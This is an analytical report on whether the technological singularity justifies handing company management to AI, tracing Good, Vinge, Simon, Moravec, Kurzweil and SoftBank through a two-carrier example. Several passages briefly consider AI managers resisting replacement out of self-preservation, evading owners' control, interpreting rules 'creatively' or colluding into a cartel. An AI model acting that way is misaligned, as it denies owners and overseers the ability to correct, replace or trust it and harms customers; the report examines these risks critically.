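# The Technological Singularity as an Argument for Machine-Run Companies

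## What does the argument say?

The technological singularity is the hypothesis that once machines surpass people at designing machines, progress will outrun human control and foresight. Some writers on business and technology conclude from it that companies should soon hand over their management to artificial intelligence. They expect firms managed by AI to outcompete firms managed by people, spend the profits on better AI, and so pull further ahead. This report calls this reasoning the singularity argument.

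Suppose two parcel carriers, Alder and Birch, serve the same towns with similar vans at similar prices. Alder's directors give an AI system access to the company's accounts and bookings, and let it set prices each morning, decide how many drivers to hire, and choose which depots get new money. Birch leaves these decisions to a pricing manager, a personnel department and an investment committee that meets every quarter. In March, Alder's system finds that afternoon deliveries in one town lose money, and it changes the price that day. Birch's committee finds the same thing in June. Alder makes many small gains like this, and its directors invest the extra money in a better system. According to the singularity argument, this cycle will continue and speed up, so Birch's directors should already be copying Alder.

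Parts of what the argument describes already exist. In *Your AI is already setting prices*, Manchon (2026) treats automated pricing as established business practice and asks whether executives would defend its rules to their customers, their board or a congressional hearing. In *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, Gil (2026) reported in July that the start-up Skyfall AI planned to spend up to $1 million on a small software or e-commerce business. Its AI would then take over pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, with people gradually stepping back. By November, Skyfall AI had bought three businesses.

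The argument borrows two terms from an older literature. The first is "intelligence explosion", which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. A machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it would design a better one, and so on at a growing pace. The second is "technological singularity", the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's name for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable from earlier experience. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes Good's passage and describes a point "where our models must be discarded". A business adviser can cite the explosion as a reason to hurry, but if Vinge is right, the adviser has no basis for saying which companies will prosper after the singularity.

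### What managers do, and how much of it a machine might take over

Shareholders own a company but mostly do not run it. Company law gives that job to a board of directors, which the shareholders elect. Möslein explains in *Robots in the Boardroom* that the board has authority over all but the most fundamental decisions. It usually appoints a chief executive, who works through other managers. Directors and managers set goals (whether to grow or pay dividends, which markets to enter), allocate money and staff, and monitor the results, for which they are also accountable. Shareholders can vote directors out, directors can dismiss the chief executive, and a court can sometimes order directors or the chief executive to pay damages.

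Much of this machinery exists because of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your interests. Armour and Eidenmüller (2020), in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, give the standard case, in which numerous shareholders with small stakes cannot easily work together to monitor managers, who may then put their own interests first. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *A Revolution in Governance*, the modern board originated in medieval merchant guilds and developed in the age of sail to protect investors in firms such as the East India Company, which traded in distant ports. An AI manager would also be an agent, and its information advantage over investors might be far greater than any ship's captain had.

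"AI runs the company" can mean at least three things.

When an AI only advises, people still make the decisions, so this is not strictly machine management. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) analyses a chief executive who consults an AI privately and so needs the board's counsel less. The best-known "robot director", an algorithm called Vital, is also an example of AI advice. In 2014 newspapers reported that Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, had given Vital a vote on its board. Möslein points out that Vital was never legally a director, and the other board members treated it as an observer.

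With bounded machine management, AI makes decisions within limits that people set. One example is Steve, which Skyfall AI markets as the world's first AI CEO. Before Steve acts, separate software checks the proposed action against the owner's rules and returns one of four results: go ahead, go ahead and tell the owner, ask for approval, or stop. An owner might let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 and approve larger ones personally.

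With full machine management, AI decides everything, including the goals. Armour and Eidenmüller expect companies without human directors to appear first as "self-driving subsidiaries", which would perform a very limited function for a parent company. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes OpenAI's five stages of AI progress. Systems at the third stage can act on a user's behalf for several days, and those at the fifth can function as entire organisations. A fully automated firm would go further than full machine management, since AI would do the other work as well as the managing.

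Labels in this area overstate the autonomy of the arrangements they describe. *AI is the Strategy* (Bohnsack and de Wet, 2025) presents a finer scale, from a company where people decide everything to an "autonomous business model". Even at the top of this scale, people set the high-level goals and remain the final authority, so it is bounded machine management. Steve is also bounded machine management, although Skyfall invites founders to let it run their products "100% autonomously". The distinction matters because evidence for one degree of machine management does not carry over to the next. For example, if a chief executive makes better decisions with an AI adviser, that is a reason to buy the adviser and arguably to keep the chief executive.

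### The five steps

Set out in order, the singularity argument runs as follows.

1. Capability: AI can, or soon will, manage at least as well as people.
2. Advantage: a company that lets AI manage it will outperform its rivals.
3. Selection: markets will shift customers and capital to such companies until the others adapt or fail.
4. Reinvestment: the winners will spend their gains on better AI, so that their lead grows faster and faster.
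5. Practical conclusion: companies, and perhaps society, should therefore speed up machine management.

The five steps combine claims from several writers, and someone who accepts one step may well reject the next. Good contributed the idea of a loop in which machines improve machines, and Vinge the idea that competition makes automation very hard to refuse, but neither stated the full chain. Later writers applied these ideas to companies. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel predicts that such firms will grow and be "selected-for at unprecedented speed", with 25% confidence in the general picture. Bohnsack and de Wet describe a lead that rivals would struggle to close.

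The capability step holds only if AI can do the whole job, not just the parts that resemble analysis. It has to notice problems nobody asked about, win over a reluctant depot manager, drop a failing project, and keep doing such things for years. Good evidence would be a long trial in which an AI system runs a business alongside people who have the same task and budget. Success at a very small company would be weak evidence that AI could run Alder, let alone a multinational. UNLEASH (2026), a human-resources outlet, objected that a company worth under $1 million, the kind Skyfall wanted to buy, contains little organisation, with no middle layer to garble a decision on the way down and no team that has quietly stopped following a policy.

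The research start-up Andon Labs put a version of the AI model Claude in charge of human workers at a San Francisco store. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) reports that Claude fired an employee who had been late to 17 of 23 shifts, but was slow to act because the employee handbook had dropped out of its working memory. Any competent supervisor would have made the same decision, probably sooner.

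Matching human managers does not yet give Alder an advantage. If Birch can rent the same system, Alder has only a few months' lead. Bohnsack and de Wet concede that where many companies can build similar agents, autonomy is not enough, and the advantage depends on the quality or exclusiveness of the AI. Alder also has to beat companies whose human managers take AI advice, not just companies that ignore AI. And its gains have to exceed what it spends on computing and what it loses through errors, which an automated system can spread quickly, and through customers who leave because they want to deal with a person.

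Comparing similar firms, ideally with AI managers assigned at random, would help test this. Skyfall AI's own early figures are limited evidence. The company reports that monthly revenue at one of its businesses grew 2.3-fold in a quarter. This figure measures revenue rather than profit and covers only one business, with no similar business to show what would have happened anyway.

The selection step is a claim about markets more than about AI. It requires that customers can switch companies and care enough to do so, that investors can see which company is better run and move their money, and that badly run companies have no other protection, such as a patent, a long contract or a patient family owner. Economists can study these conditions without AI managers by measuring how quickly well-managed human-run firms take business from poorly managed ones. The phrase "adapt or fail" also covers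 two different outcomes. Birch may adapt, in which case machine management spreads and Alder's lead shrinks, or it may fail and leave the towns to Alder.

Only the reinvestment step resembles an intelligence explosion, and it works indirectly. In Good's version, the machine improves its successor directly because it excels at designing machines. Alder's system is good at running parcel deliveries, so it can improve its successor only by raising profits. Alder spends those profits on better AI, which manages the company better and raises profits again. Gains can be lost at every step. Competition may reduce the profits, shareholders may want them as dividends, and the supplier that sells Alder an improved system can sell it to Birch the following week.

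After the leaks, the outcome depends on the returns to reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Suppose Alder's first upgrade raises the quality of its management by 10 per cent on some agreed scale, and each round of upgrading takes a year. If the extra profit pays for a further 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on by halves, quality levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. If the profit pays for another 10 per cent every round, quality grows at a steady compound rate. Only growth at a rising rate, such as 10 per cent in the first round, 12 in the second and 14.4 in the third, should be called an explosion.

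In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recast Good's idea in similar terms, as a question about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", and called the subject an open problem. For the company version, it would help to have records of how much improvement each extra unit of spending on AI has bought so far, and of whether firms that manage with AI reinvest their gains in it and get larger gains in return. Bohnsack and de Wet offer a related mechanism, "compounding intelligence", in which a system that operates more gathers more data and so gets better. That could make a leader hard to catch, but the lead would not necessarily grow faster and faster, since the system may learn much less from the thousandth day of data than from the first.

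### Forecasts and advice

The first four steps are predictions that events can confirm or refute. Even if all four are correct, the practical conclusion about what somebody should do does not follow without a further premise about what is worth wanting.

For the owners of Birch, the premise might be that the company ought to survive and make money. For society, the premise must be broader, because competition that every company is wise to join may still lead to an outcome nobody would choose. The essay *Ascended Economy?* gives an example in which a battery company replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its employees with robots, and its chief executive with a superintelligent business program. Each replacement is a good decision if the goal is profit, but each also removes people who had other purposes, until it becomes hard to say whom the batteries are for.

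The argument depends just as much on what one thinks a company is for. According to *Boards of directors have critical new responsibilities in the AI era*, if leadership comes down to making the right bets, an algorithm could in principle do all of it. The management theorist Peter Drucker saw the corporation primarily as a social institution. On that view, outperforming every human chief executive on profit would not be enough to show that an AI should lead.

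Someone can accept the forecast of a singularity without accepting the advice to let machines run companies, or the reverse. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, but he named human extinction as one possible result, so his forecast was hardly a recommendation. The abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but this advice doesn't address who should run a company. An owner can hand pricing and refunds to Steve because a human manager costs too much, without having any opinion about the singularity.

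The forecasts can also come true separately. Suppose the capability, advantage and selection steps hold but the reinvestment step fails. Alder wins customers, and over the next few years the other carriers either buy comparable systems or go out of business. Every surviving carrier now has a machine manager, parcels cost less to send, and profits return to roughly their old level. Machine-run firms have won without an explosion. In that world, Birch's owners can reasonably wait a while, lose some business, and buy a system once it is cheaper and its faults are better known. If Alder's lead does accelerate, waiting is much riskier, because each month of delay widens a gap that later spending may never close. The practical conclusion is therefore urgent mostly because of the reinvestment step.

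## What did Good and Vinge say about organisations and competition?

The loop behind the reinvestment step first appears in a talk Good gave at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. An "explosion" would then occur, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The outcome might be Utopia or human extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

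Good worried about the speed of the change. He suspected that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was close to a critical size, so there would be very little time between having no very good machine and having a great many superb ones. He valued experiments on ordinary computers partly because they would lengthen that time and let people adapt. By 1965, however, he was writing that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

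In the same talk, Good defined learning in a way that fits a company surprisingly well. An organisation with an aim and a procedure for pursuing it learns if it changes the procedure in response to experience and tends to improve it. Good called improving the method of making such changes "learning of type II", and he allowed for further types above that. Birch learns in the ordinary sense if it raises its prices in a town where it keeps losing money. If its directors notice that a quarterly committee reacts too slowly and tell it to meet monthly, that is type II. Good had automata and the layers of the brain in mind, but companies run by people already learn in both ways, and this has not led to runaway growth. An explosion also needs high enough returns to reinvestment.

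### A committee of machines

Good's 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* described how people might reach the intelligence explosion. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. If genius costs only slightly more than ordinary ability, a company that could afford a competent AI manager could also afford a brilliant one, and so could its rivals.

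Such machines would communicate well enough to act as a single machine. Good wrote that this would give them an advantage over human committees, which depend on "the slow medium of speech". This is the closest he came to explaining why a company managed by AI might beat one managed by people. Birch's committee takes three months to act on something that Alder's system acts on in a day, and it spends some of that time writing reports and waiting for the meeting. Faster communication would help with that. But committees also exist because their members want different things, and they would still disagree however fast they communicated. For example, the person who runs the depots wants new vans, and the finance director wants to pay down debt.

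Good assumed that machines would not have this difficulty, even on the largest scale. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into one machine. He wanted the world to end up with a single machine under United Nations control, because several machines might come into conflict.

The singularity argument depends on the two companies' systems staying separate, because otherwise Alder can't win Birch's customers. If their pricing systems did what Good hoped the American and Russian machines would do, the result would be a cartel, and the towns would pay more for parcels.

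Good's machines would advise people rather than manage them. They would make "useful political and economic suggestions", partly to compensate for the overpopulation and unemployment that the machines themselves would cause. Good joked that the suggestions would have to come in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". Robots would take their orders from people.

Good's essay mentions business twice. In one passage, he admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and that people might have to make do with machines that combined a little intelligence with an immense memory. Even these would "almost certainly transform both scientific research and trading methods". He guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. His forecast about trading, which did not depend on an explosion, has turned out much better, since many companies now let software set their prices.

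The other mention is in a note, where Good wondered whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might have insuperable problems of organisation, "just as business organisations and countries can be too large". He suggested this as a possible reason why genius seems close to madness, but preferred other explanations, such as the bad treatment geniuses often get in their youth. The idea deserved more attention, because an AI system may become harder to coordinate as it grows, and so may the company it manages. If Alder gets worse at running itself after the hundredth town, its lead may stop growing however much it spends on better AI.

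In another note, he passes on R. A. Fairthorne's warning that experiments on organisations such as artificial neural nets can be very misleading when there are too few components. The same caution applies to trials of AI managers in tiny companies.

### The paragraph about the explosion

The technology site Gizmodo describes one paragraph of Good's 1965 paper as "a simple and elegant proof" that discussions of the singularity rarely leave out. Set out in steps, Good's reasoning runs:

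1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

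Good's argument is elegant, but it isn't a proof, because it compares the machine with "any man however clever", whereas large organisations design modern computers. A machine could outdo any individual engineer and still do worse than ten thousand engineers with laboratories, suppliers and years of notes. To conclude that the machine could design something better than itself, we must also assume that it, or many copies of it, can match the organisation that built it.

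The fact that a machine could design a better one also does not mean that it would. It may lack the money, chips or permission to build the better machine, or may find each improvement harder than the last. Good discussed one obstacle, taken from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

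Company owners might find that answer less reassuring than the story. A human chief executive who helps choose a successor may favour somebody unthreatening, and an AI manager with any tendency to preserve itself would give equally suspect advice about upgrades. Letting the AI expand at the company's expense instead would raise a familiar complaint about human managers, that they build empires with shareholders' money.

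Good's proviso about docility applies only to his claim about the last invention, not to his prediction of an intelligence explosion. The docility he asked for is also odd, because the people in charge would have to learn from the machine how to supervise it. This is an extreme form of the principal-agent problem, similar to a board having to ask its chief executive how to detect the chief executive's own lies.

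The paper does discuss economic value. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that it was pointless to build a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that doubling the cost would produce ultraintelligence. Starting from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, he valued the ultraintelligent machine at "a megakeynes", a million times as much. He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make it redundant.

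A megakeynes is the machine's value to the world. An owner could reinvest only the share it collected, and Good did not ask how large that share would be. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a keynes, or about £100 million, and thought even that might be hard to raise before the machine existed. He hoped that the achievements of people working very closely with computers would, by about 1980, encourage "the donation of large grants". So he expected the money to come from donors rather than customers.

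Good thought that, until the ultraintelligent machine arrived, partnerships between people and machines would perhaps do the best intellectual work, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. This gives companies a reason to buy their managers better computers.

Good's later proposals were also about pooling control. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines and mentioned a scheme for peace through computerised international cooperation.

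### Vinge on competition

Rivalry becomes central in Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), the magazine version of a paper he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge expected "automation replacing higher- and higher-level jobs". He pointed to programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design, which had already relieved people of low-level drudgery. He thought that truly productive work would in time belong to a smaller and smaller elite, and that real technological unemployment would arrive. He did not mention managers, but nothing in the passage exempts them.

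He presented all this as a symptom people would notice as the Singularity approached, and didn't suggest that anyone should help it along. Another symptom he listed was that ideas would spread ever faster, and even the most radical would quickly become commonplace. If so, Birch would learn Alder's methods sooner each time, which is a problem for the corporate argument.

Competition matters most in Vinge's argument about bans. He argued that progress towards the Singularity would continue even if every government feared it, because advances in automation bring such strong economic, military and even artistic advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". On this view, a ban holds back only those who obey it, and they lose to those who don't. Vinge gave no example of a ban that had failed in this way, and he did not discuss enforcement, on which the success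 of a ban depends. He also assumed that every advance in automation brings an advantage. Plenty of companies have bought systems that didn't, so this assumption needs its own evidence.

Vinge did not conclude from the passage that a company should automate before someone else does, though a business adviser easily could. Having argued that nobody could prevent or confine the Singularity, he asked how bad the world after it might be and answered "pretty bad". His own advice was modest. He thought people could still influence the initial conditions, as small things trigger an avalanche, although it might not be clear which way to push.

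Vinge made a similar argument about safety. He thought that if rules built into a superhuman machine's mind were strict enough to control it, they would also make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous machines.

This reasoning applies to some limits on ordinary business software but not others. Suppose the owner of a company managed by Steve requires approval for refunds above $30, and a rival removes its own limit. The rival settles complaints faster and may win customers. It may also pay the same fraudster repeatedly, in which case the limit was good for business and competition will favour keeping it. The worry is about rules that protect outsiders. The company bears the cost of these rules while others get the benefit, so competition can push it to drop them even when they do far more good than harm.

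Vinge also said that a superhuman machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. The singularity argument depends on Alder's owners collecting the gains from its machine. If the machine escapes their control, Alder could win every customer in the region and its owners could still get nothing.

Vinge discussed organisations most fully under the heading of "intelligence amplification", which means making people more intelligent by connecting them with computers and with one another. He thought this was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone. He proposed local networks that would make a team more effective than its members, with new "Rules of Order" to keep the group focused and separate people's expertise from their egos. He also wanted decision-support software that took guidance from its users as well as informing them,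 and chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers.

Good compared his machines with a committee whose members communicate slowly, and Vinge proposed improving such committees. If that works, Birch could respond to Alder with a better-connected team of human managers.

Vinge had hoped this route would be clearly safer, but it disappointed him. He thought amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that evolution has left people inclined to see competition as deadly. He wrote that much of this deadliness may be unnecessary in a world where losers "take on the winners' tricks" and the winners absorb them into their enterprises. This is the closest he came to describing competition between companies, and he made it sound fairly gentle. His remark supports the selection step, since the winners' methods spread, but not the idea of an ever-growing lead, because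 losers who copy those methods catch up.

He also described how the forecast might fail. Hardware improvements would level off because people could not automate the design work behind them. Commercial products might still be awesome, and people would probably remember the period as a golden age, but the runaway would never come. Companies could still make a great deal of money from automation.

### Early replies to Vinge

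By 1998 scientists, economists and science fiction writers had answered Vinge, and several of their objections concern organisations as much as machines.

Some critics expected machines to surpass people but doubted that everything would then change within weeks. A superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, and the improvement came as they redesigned their procedures around the new machines. This is a good objection to a sudden singularity, but a weaker one to the corporate argument, which can still hold if change is slow, because if reorganising a company takes ten years, the one that starts first may benefit most.

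Others disputed the idea that machines designing smarter machines would make progress accelerate. Engineers had been getting better computer tools for decades, yet chips had not improved any faster, because the design problems had become harder too. A single gain in intelligence might raise output once without making it grow any faster afterwards.

The objection most relevant to companies is that technology spreads through trade, publication and imitation, which helps followers catch up. In Sweden, mobile phones were a toy for the rich in the 1980s and a common possession in the 1990s. The objection accepts something close to the reinvestment step, that whoever gets a useful new technology first gains an advantage and so is more likely to get the next one early. If this happens faster than technology spreads, the gap between leaders and followers widens. But advanced projects also need specialists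 from many fields, so a small group is unlikely to stay ahead in all of them unless it hires many more people. For the parcel carriers, the outcome depends on whether Alder can use its lead to build a better system before Birch gets the current one.

Critics also disputed Vinge's claim that nobody can see past the Singularity. They argued that if several independent agents still compete afterwards, economics should predict some of what they do. Anyone who uses the Singularity to advise companies has to agree with the critics on this point.

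### Profits, market share and reinvestment

Good and Vinge wrote very little about money. Vinge put "economic" first in a list of three kinds of competitive advantage, but he did not say whether a company that automates would cut its prices and gain market share, hold its prices and gain profit, or lose both when its rivals automated too. Good expected machines to transform trading methods but did not say which traders would gain. Neither described a firm that spends its earnings on a better machine and earns more as a result.

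Good and Vinge did not need a machine-run company for their arguments, because Good's machines improve their successors directly. The corporate version adds profit as an intermediate step. That step needs its own defence, since a parcel carrier can double its profits without getting any better at designing machines.

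## Who turned the singularity into an argument about companies, and why?

Business scholars were asking whether machines would run companies before Good published his paragraph about the intelligence explosion, and they did not need to expect an explosion to ask it. In 1960 the business school at Carnegie Tech in Pittsburgh marked its tenth anniversary with a book. The editors asked Herbert Simon, a professor there and a founder of research on artificial intelligence, to describe the world of 1985 and answer the question "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?"

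Simon predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" people would have the technical ability to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations", including the chief executive's. But he thought that this ability "says nothing of how we shall use them". That would depend on comparative advantage, the economic principle that people and machines should each do the tasks at which they are relatively best, even if one of them is better at everything. In an example of Simon's that Langlois (2002) quotes in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, computers make investment decisions a hundred times as fast as executives and handle employees' grievances ten times as fast, with equal quality in both. The company should then give investment decisions to the computers and grievances to the executives.

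Comparative advantage guarantees the executives work, but the work may pay very little. If an hour of computer time costs $20, and the computer settles as many grievances in an hour as a person does in ten, no company has a reason to pay a person more than $2 an hour for the work. If computer time costs $500 an hour, the limit rises to $50. So executives can earn a living from their comparative advantage only while computer time is expensive, or while computers still do part of the job badly.

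Simon had no management software to sell, but he took part in all of the school's team research during its first five years, according to *Computer Science*, an encyclopedia article on AI and economics. The RAND Corporation, the Ford Foundation, the US Air Force and the US Navy provided most of the money. At RAND he met Allen Newell, and they studied air-defence crews as processors of information. Someone who thinks of a crew, a manager and a computer that way will naturally ask which does the job most cheaply. The RAND paper *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) had already argued that once programmers solve the technical problems, the choice between person and computer depends less on feasibility than on economic and other consequences.

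### How Simon's forecast held up

Langlois, an economist writing in 2002, thought Simon's economics had held up much better than his timeline for computers. Simon had expected computers to duplicate the brain's problem-solving within about ten years, but they had not done so by 1970. In a 1994 interview, he still maintained that all his predictions had come true except the one about a computer beating the world chess champion, which he said was late by a factor of only four.

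Langlois thought that Simon's account of how people and machines would divide the work had lasted. Simon had noticed two ways to cope with an unpredictable world: build something flexible, or make the world more predictable. An explorer takes the first approach by walking over rough ground, and a railway company takes the second by laying track. Langlois argued that machines are mostly useful where the world has been made predictable, and that companies need people to deal with everything else. A computer maker's website can offer any processor on its menu, but it can't help a customer who wants something else. In a parcel company that divided work this way, software would choose among the known routes, and a manager would deal with a driver who had stopped answering the phone.

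Managers would thus keep their jobs but lose the routine parts. Langlois cites Shoshana Zuboff, who found that companies had long done something similar. They took the systematic parts of executives' work and gave them to middle managers and clerks, which left the executives with the judgement calls and, if anything, more prestige.

Langlois's conclusion rested on the claim that it would continue to make economic sense to build machines that each do a narrow set of things well. Large language models have weakened this claim. Training one is very expensive, but the same model can then price parcels, draft contracts and answer an angry driver at little extra cost, so building a general machine is now cheaper than building many narrow ones. Whether people keep the ambiguous work now depends on how well AI does it, and trials of AI managers are a better guide to that than the theory of comparative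 advantage.

Other forecasters protected themselves by being vague. *Will Management Be Automated By 1975*, a note in *Management Science*, answers yes if automation means systems planning, investing in the latest machines to help with the work, or using mathematics beyond simple arithmetic. A company could do any of these and still have a person in every managerial post.

### Moravec's robot corporations

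Simon's corporation still had people in it, but Hans Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993) described companies with none. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, expected robots with the general competence of human beings between 2030 and 2040. An owner could give one a goal as broad as "earn a living", and it would work out how to do it. He thought the first fully automated companies would evolve from existing firms near cities, and later ones would move to cheaper sites that are too hot, too poisonous or too far underground for people.

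These companies would have human owners. Moravec observed that a company can replace its workers with something more efficient, but shareholders keep their shares until they sell them, so they would go on collecting dividends from firms that employed nobody. He doubted that everyone else would accept this, and expected voters to tax the robot companies heavily and pay out the money as a pension, lowering the retirement age until it approached birth.

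Moravec's companies would have no human directors to supervise the machines, so he put the supervision into the software. Each company's basic motives would include something like the whole body of corporate law, with human rights and antitrust provisions, so that it would have no desire to cheat. He conceded that such companies might interpret the law creatively and would need a period of tuning. This brings back the principal-agent problem, because whoever does the tuning has to recognise a creative interpretation devised by something much cleverer than they are.

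Moravec's companies compete hard, but none dominates the market. Ordinary manufactured goods become too cheap to earn much profit. To pay their taxes, companies have to keep inventing products that choosy human customers want, and antitrust rules force overgrown companies to split into competing ones. Automated research speeds up progress across the whole economy, but no single firm keeps the gains for long. Moravec therefore accepted the capability step and a severe form of the selection step, but in the world he described, the reinvestment step would fail for any one company.

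In his later book *Robot*, people have less control. According to the summary in The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), an article that also offers the book for sale, machines would have taken over marketing, engineering and executive decisions by around 2040. Superhuman minds would direct the robot corporations, and people would own them "only nominally". A nominal owner may receive the dividends but cannot understand the management well enough to correct or dismiss it. *Ascended Economy?* later described a scenario in which companies have no human owners either.

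Moravec wrote for general readers and did not tell companies to hurry. As a roboticist he had a professional stake in a future full of robots, though he candidly listed "speculative writing" among the kinds of labour that serve questionable needs. His forecast that robots able to learn on the job might become the largest industry on earth soon after 2010 was much too early. His view that reasoning is easier to automate than seeing and moving, which Simon shared, was sounder, and it implies that a finance director's job is at risk sooner than a janitor's.

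### Kurzweil and "economic suicide"

The shift from describing such companies to warning existing ones owes much to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who founded companies that sold software for reading text and recognising speech. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that competition drives technology towards machines that match and then exceed human intelligence, through millions of small advances that each pay for themselves. Giving up technological progress, he wrote, would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies, and nations".

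Kurzweil was answering the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted researchers to give up some dangerous lines of work, so his warning was about technology in general, not who should manage a company. He supported narrow restrictions, such as a ban on devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. But his warning that companies risk suicide is easy to take out of context and use in a sales presentation.

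Kurzweil called his law "fundamentally an economic theory" in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, in a passage that TCS Daily (2005) quotes. The mathematics in the earlier essay is simple. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V:

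V = aW, and dW/dt = bV.

Here a and b are constants, and dW/dt is the speed at which W grows. Together the equations make knowledge grow at a steady compound rate, ab. That is fast, but it isn't an explosion. To get a rising rate, Kurzweil adds the total amount of money spent on computing, N, and assumes that it grows exponentially too:

dW/dt = bNV.

The growth rate is now abN, which rises as spending rises. All the extra acceleration comes from the extra money, and the model assumes that the money will keep coming. It also assumes that computing adds knowledge in proportion to its power, however much people already know, so discoveries never get harder. The model describes the world's whole computing industry and doesn't show that one company's profits would buy that company a growing lead.

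Kurzweil's experience in business is better evidence, though some of it counts against the singularity argument. Each more intelligent version of his speech-recognition software sold better than the last. The previous version sold for perhaps a quarter of the current one's price, and his company could not give away the version before that. Some competitors that fell behind went out of business. This supports the selection step, at least for products.

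But the three main survivors' software stayed very close in intelligence, so none of them pulled ahead. Customers also got much of the gain. By Kurzweil's figures, such software cost $5,000 and recognised 1,000 words in 1985, while in 2000 it cost $50 and recognised 100,000. Companies in a market like that have to reinvest constantly to keep up with each other.

In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in California, which grants no ordinary degrees and has taught executives about fast-improving technologies. Salim Ismail, its first executive director, later wrote *Exponential Organizations* (2014) with two co-authors. According to its subtitle, new organisations are "ten times better, faster, and cheaper than yours". These organisations still had human leaders, but Ismail was warning managers about their competitors, whereas Moravec had described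 robot companies to anyone who was curious.

### Son's hurry

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, used the singularity to explain how he was investing his own and other people's money. In February 2017 he told a telecoms conference in Barcelona that computers would exceed human intelligence within three decades (Pressman, 2017, *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*). Son gave this as the reason for SoftBank's new Vision Fund, which was to invest $100 billion. "That's why I'm in a hurry – to aggregate the cash, to invest," he said (Newstalk, 2017, *The singularity is coming, says SoftBank CEO*).

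Son used the same forecast to justify different kinds of purchases. SoftBank had paid $32 billion for the British chip designer ARM, and Son expected a trillion chips over the next twenty years, including one in a shoe that would be smarter than its wearer. SoftBank also owned about 40 per cent of the satellite company OneWeb, because Son believed that networks on land would not be enough for the singularity era. VentureBeat (2017) reports that he said the Vision Fund was larger than all the world's other venture funds combined but still too small.

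His results have swung wildly. Fortune (2024) reports that the Vision Fund lost a record $32 billion in the year to March 2023, after big disappointments such as the Indonesian ride-hailing and shopping company GoTo. The next year it gained $4.6 billion. In the year to March 2026 it gained about $46 billion, and Quartz (2026) attributes almost all of that to the rising valuation of SoftBank's stake in OpenAI.

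Son wrote in SoftBank Group's (2025) annual report that he had believed in artificial superintelligence for fifty years. Because he held this belief throughout, it cannot explain why one year went so much better than another, and it gave him little help in distinguishing an investment like OpenAI from one like GoTo. OpenAI's valuation also depends partly on how many other investors share his forecast. Son had a large investment in OpenAI and therefore a strong reason to reject talk of a bubble. At the 2026 shareholders' meeting he called such talk "blasphemy against AI", according to The Standard's *Talk of a bubble is blasphemy against AI, says SoftBank's Son*.

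SoftBank also sells AI to other companies. In *CEO New Year's Message*, Miyakawa (2026) describes "Crystal intelligence", which the group's telecoms company announced in February 2025, as an initiative to transform the way Japanese companies manage themselves. The group therefore gains if investors believe Son, and also if Japanese managers do. Son himself uses AI in a more traditional way, as an adviser. In *CEO Message*, Son (2026) tells investors that he consults ChatGPT many times a day as a sounding board.

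### Selling the forecast to chief executives

By 2025, consultants and software vendors were presenting the argument to chief executives as a competitive threat. The consultancy BCG started from Microsoft's more modest idea of a "frontier firm", in which AI agents carry out the work and people oversee them. Microsoft expects every organisation to start becoming one within five years. BCG went further and described an "AI-only firm", with an AI chief executive and no employees. It asked readers to imagine being an insurance executive who wakes up to find that such a firm has just launched. The new firm charges half as much and settles claims in minutes, and within hours the executive's own company has lost much of its stock market value.

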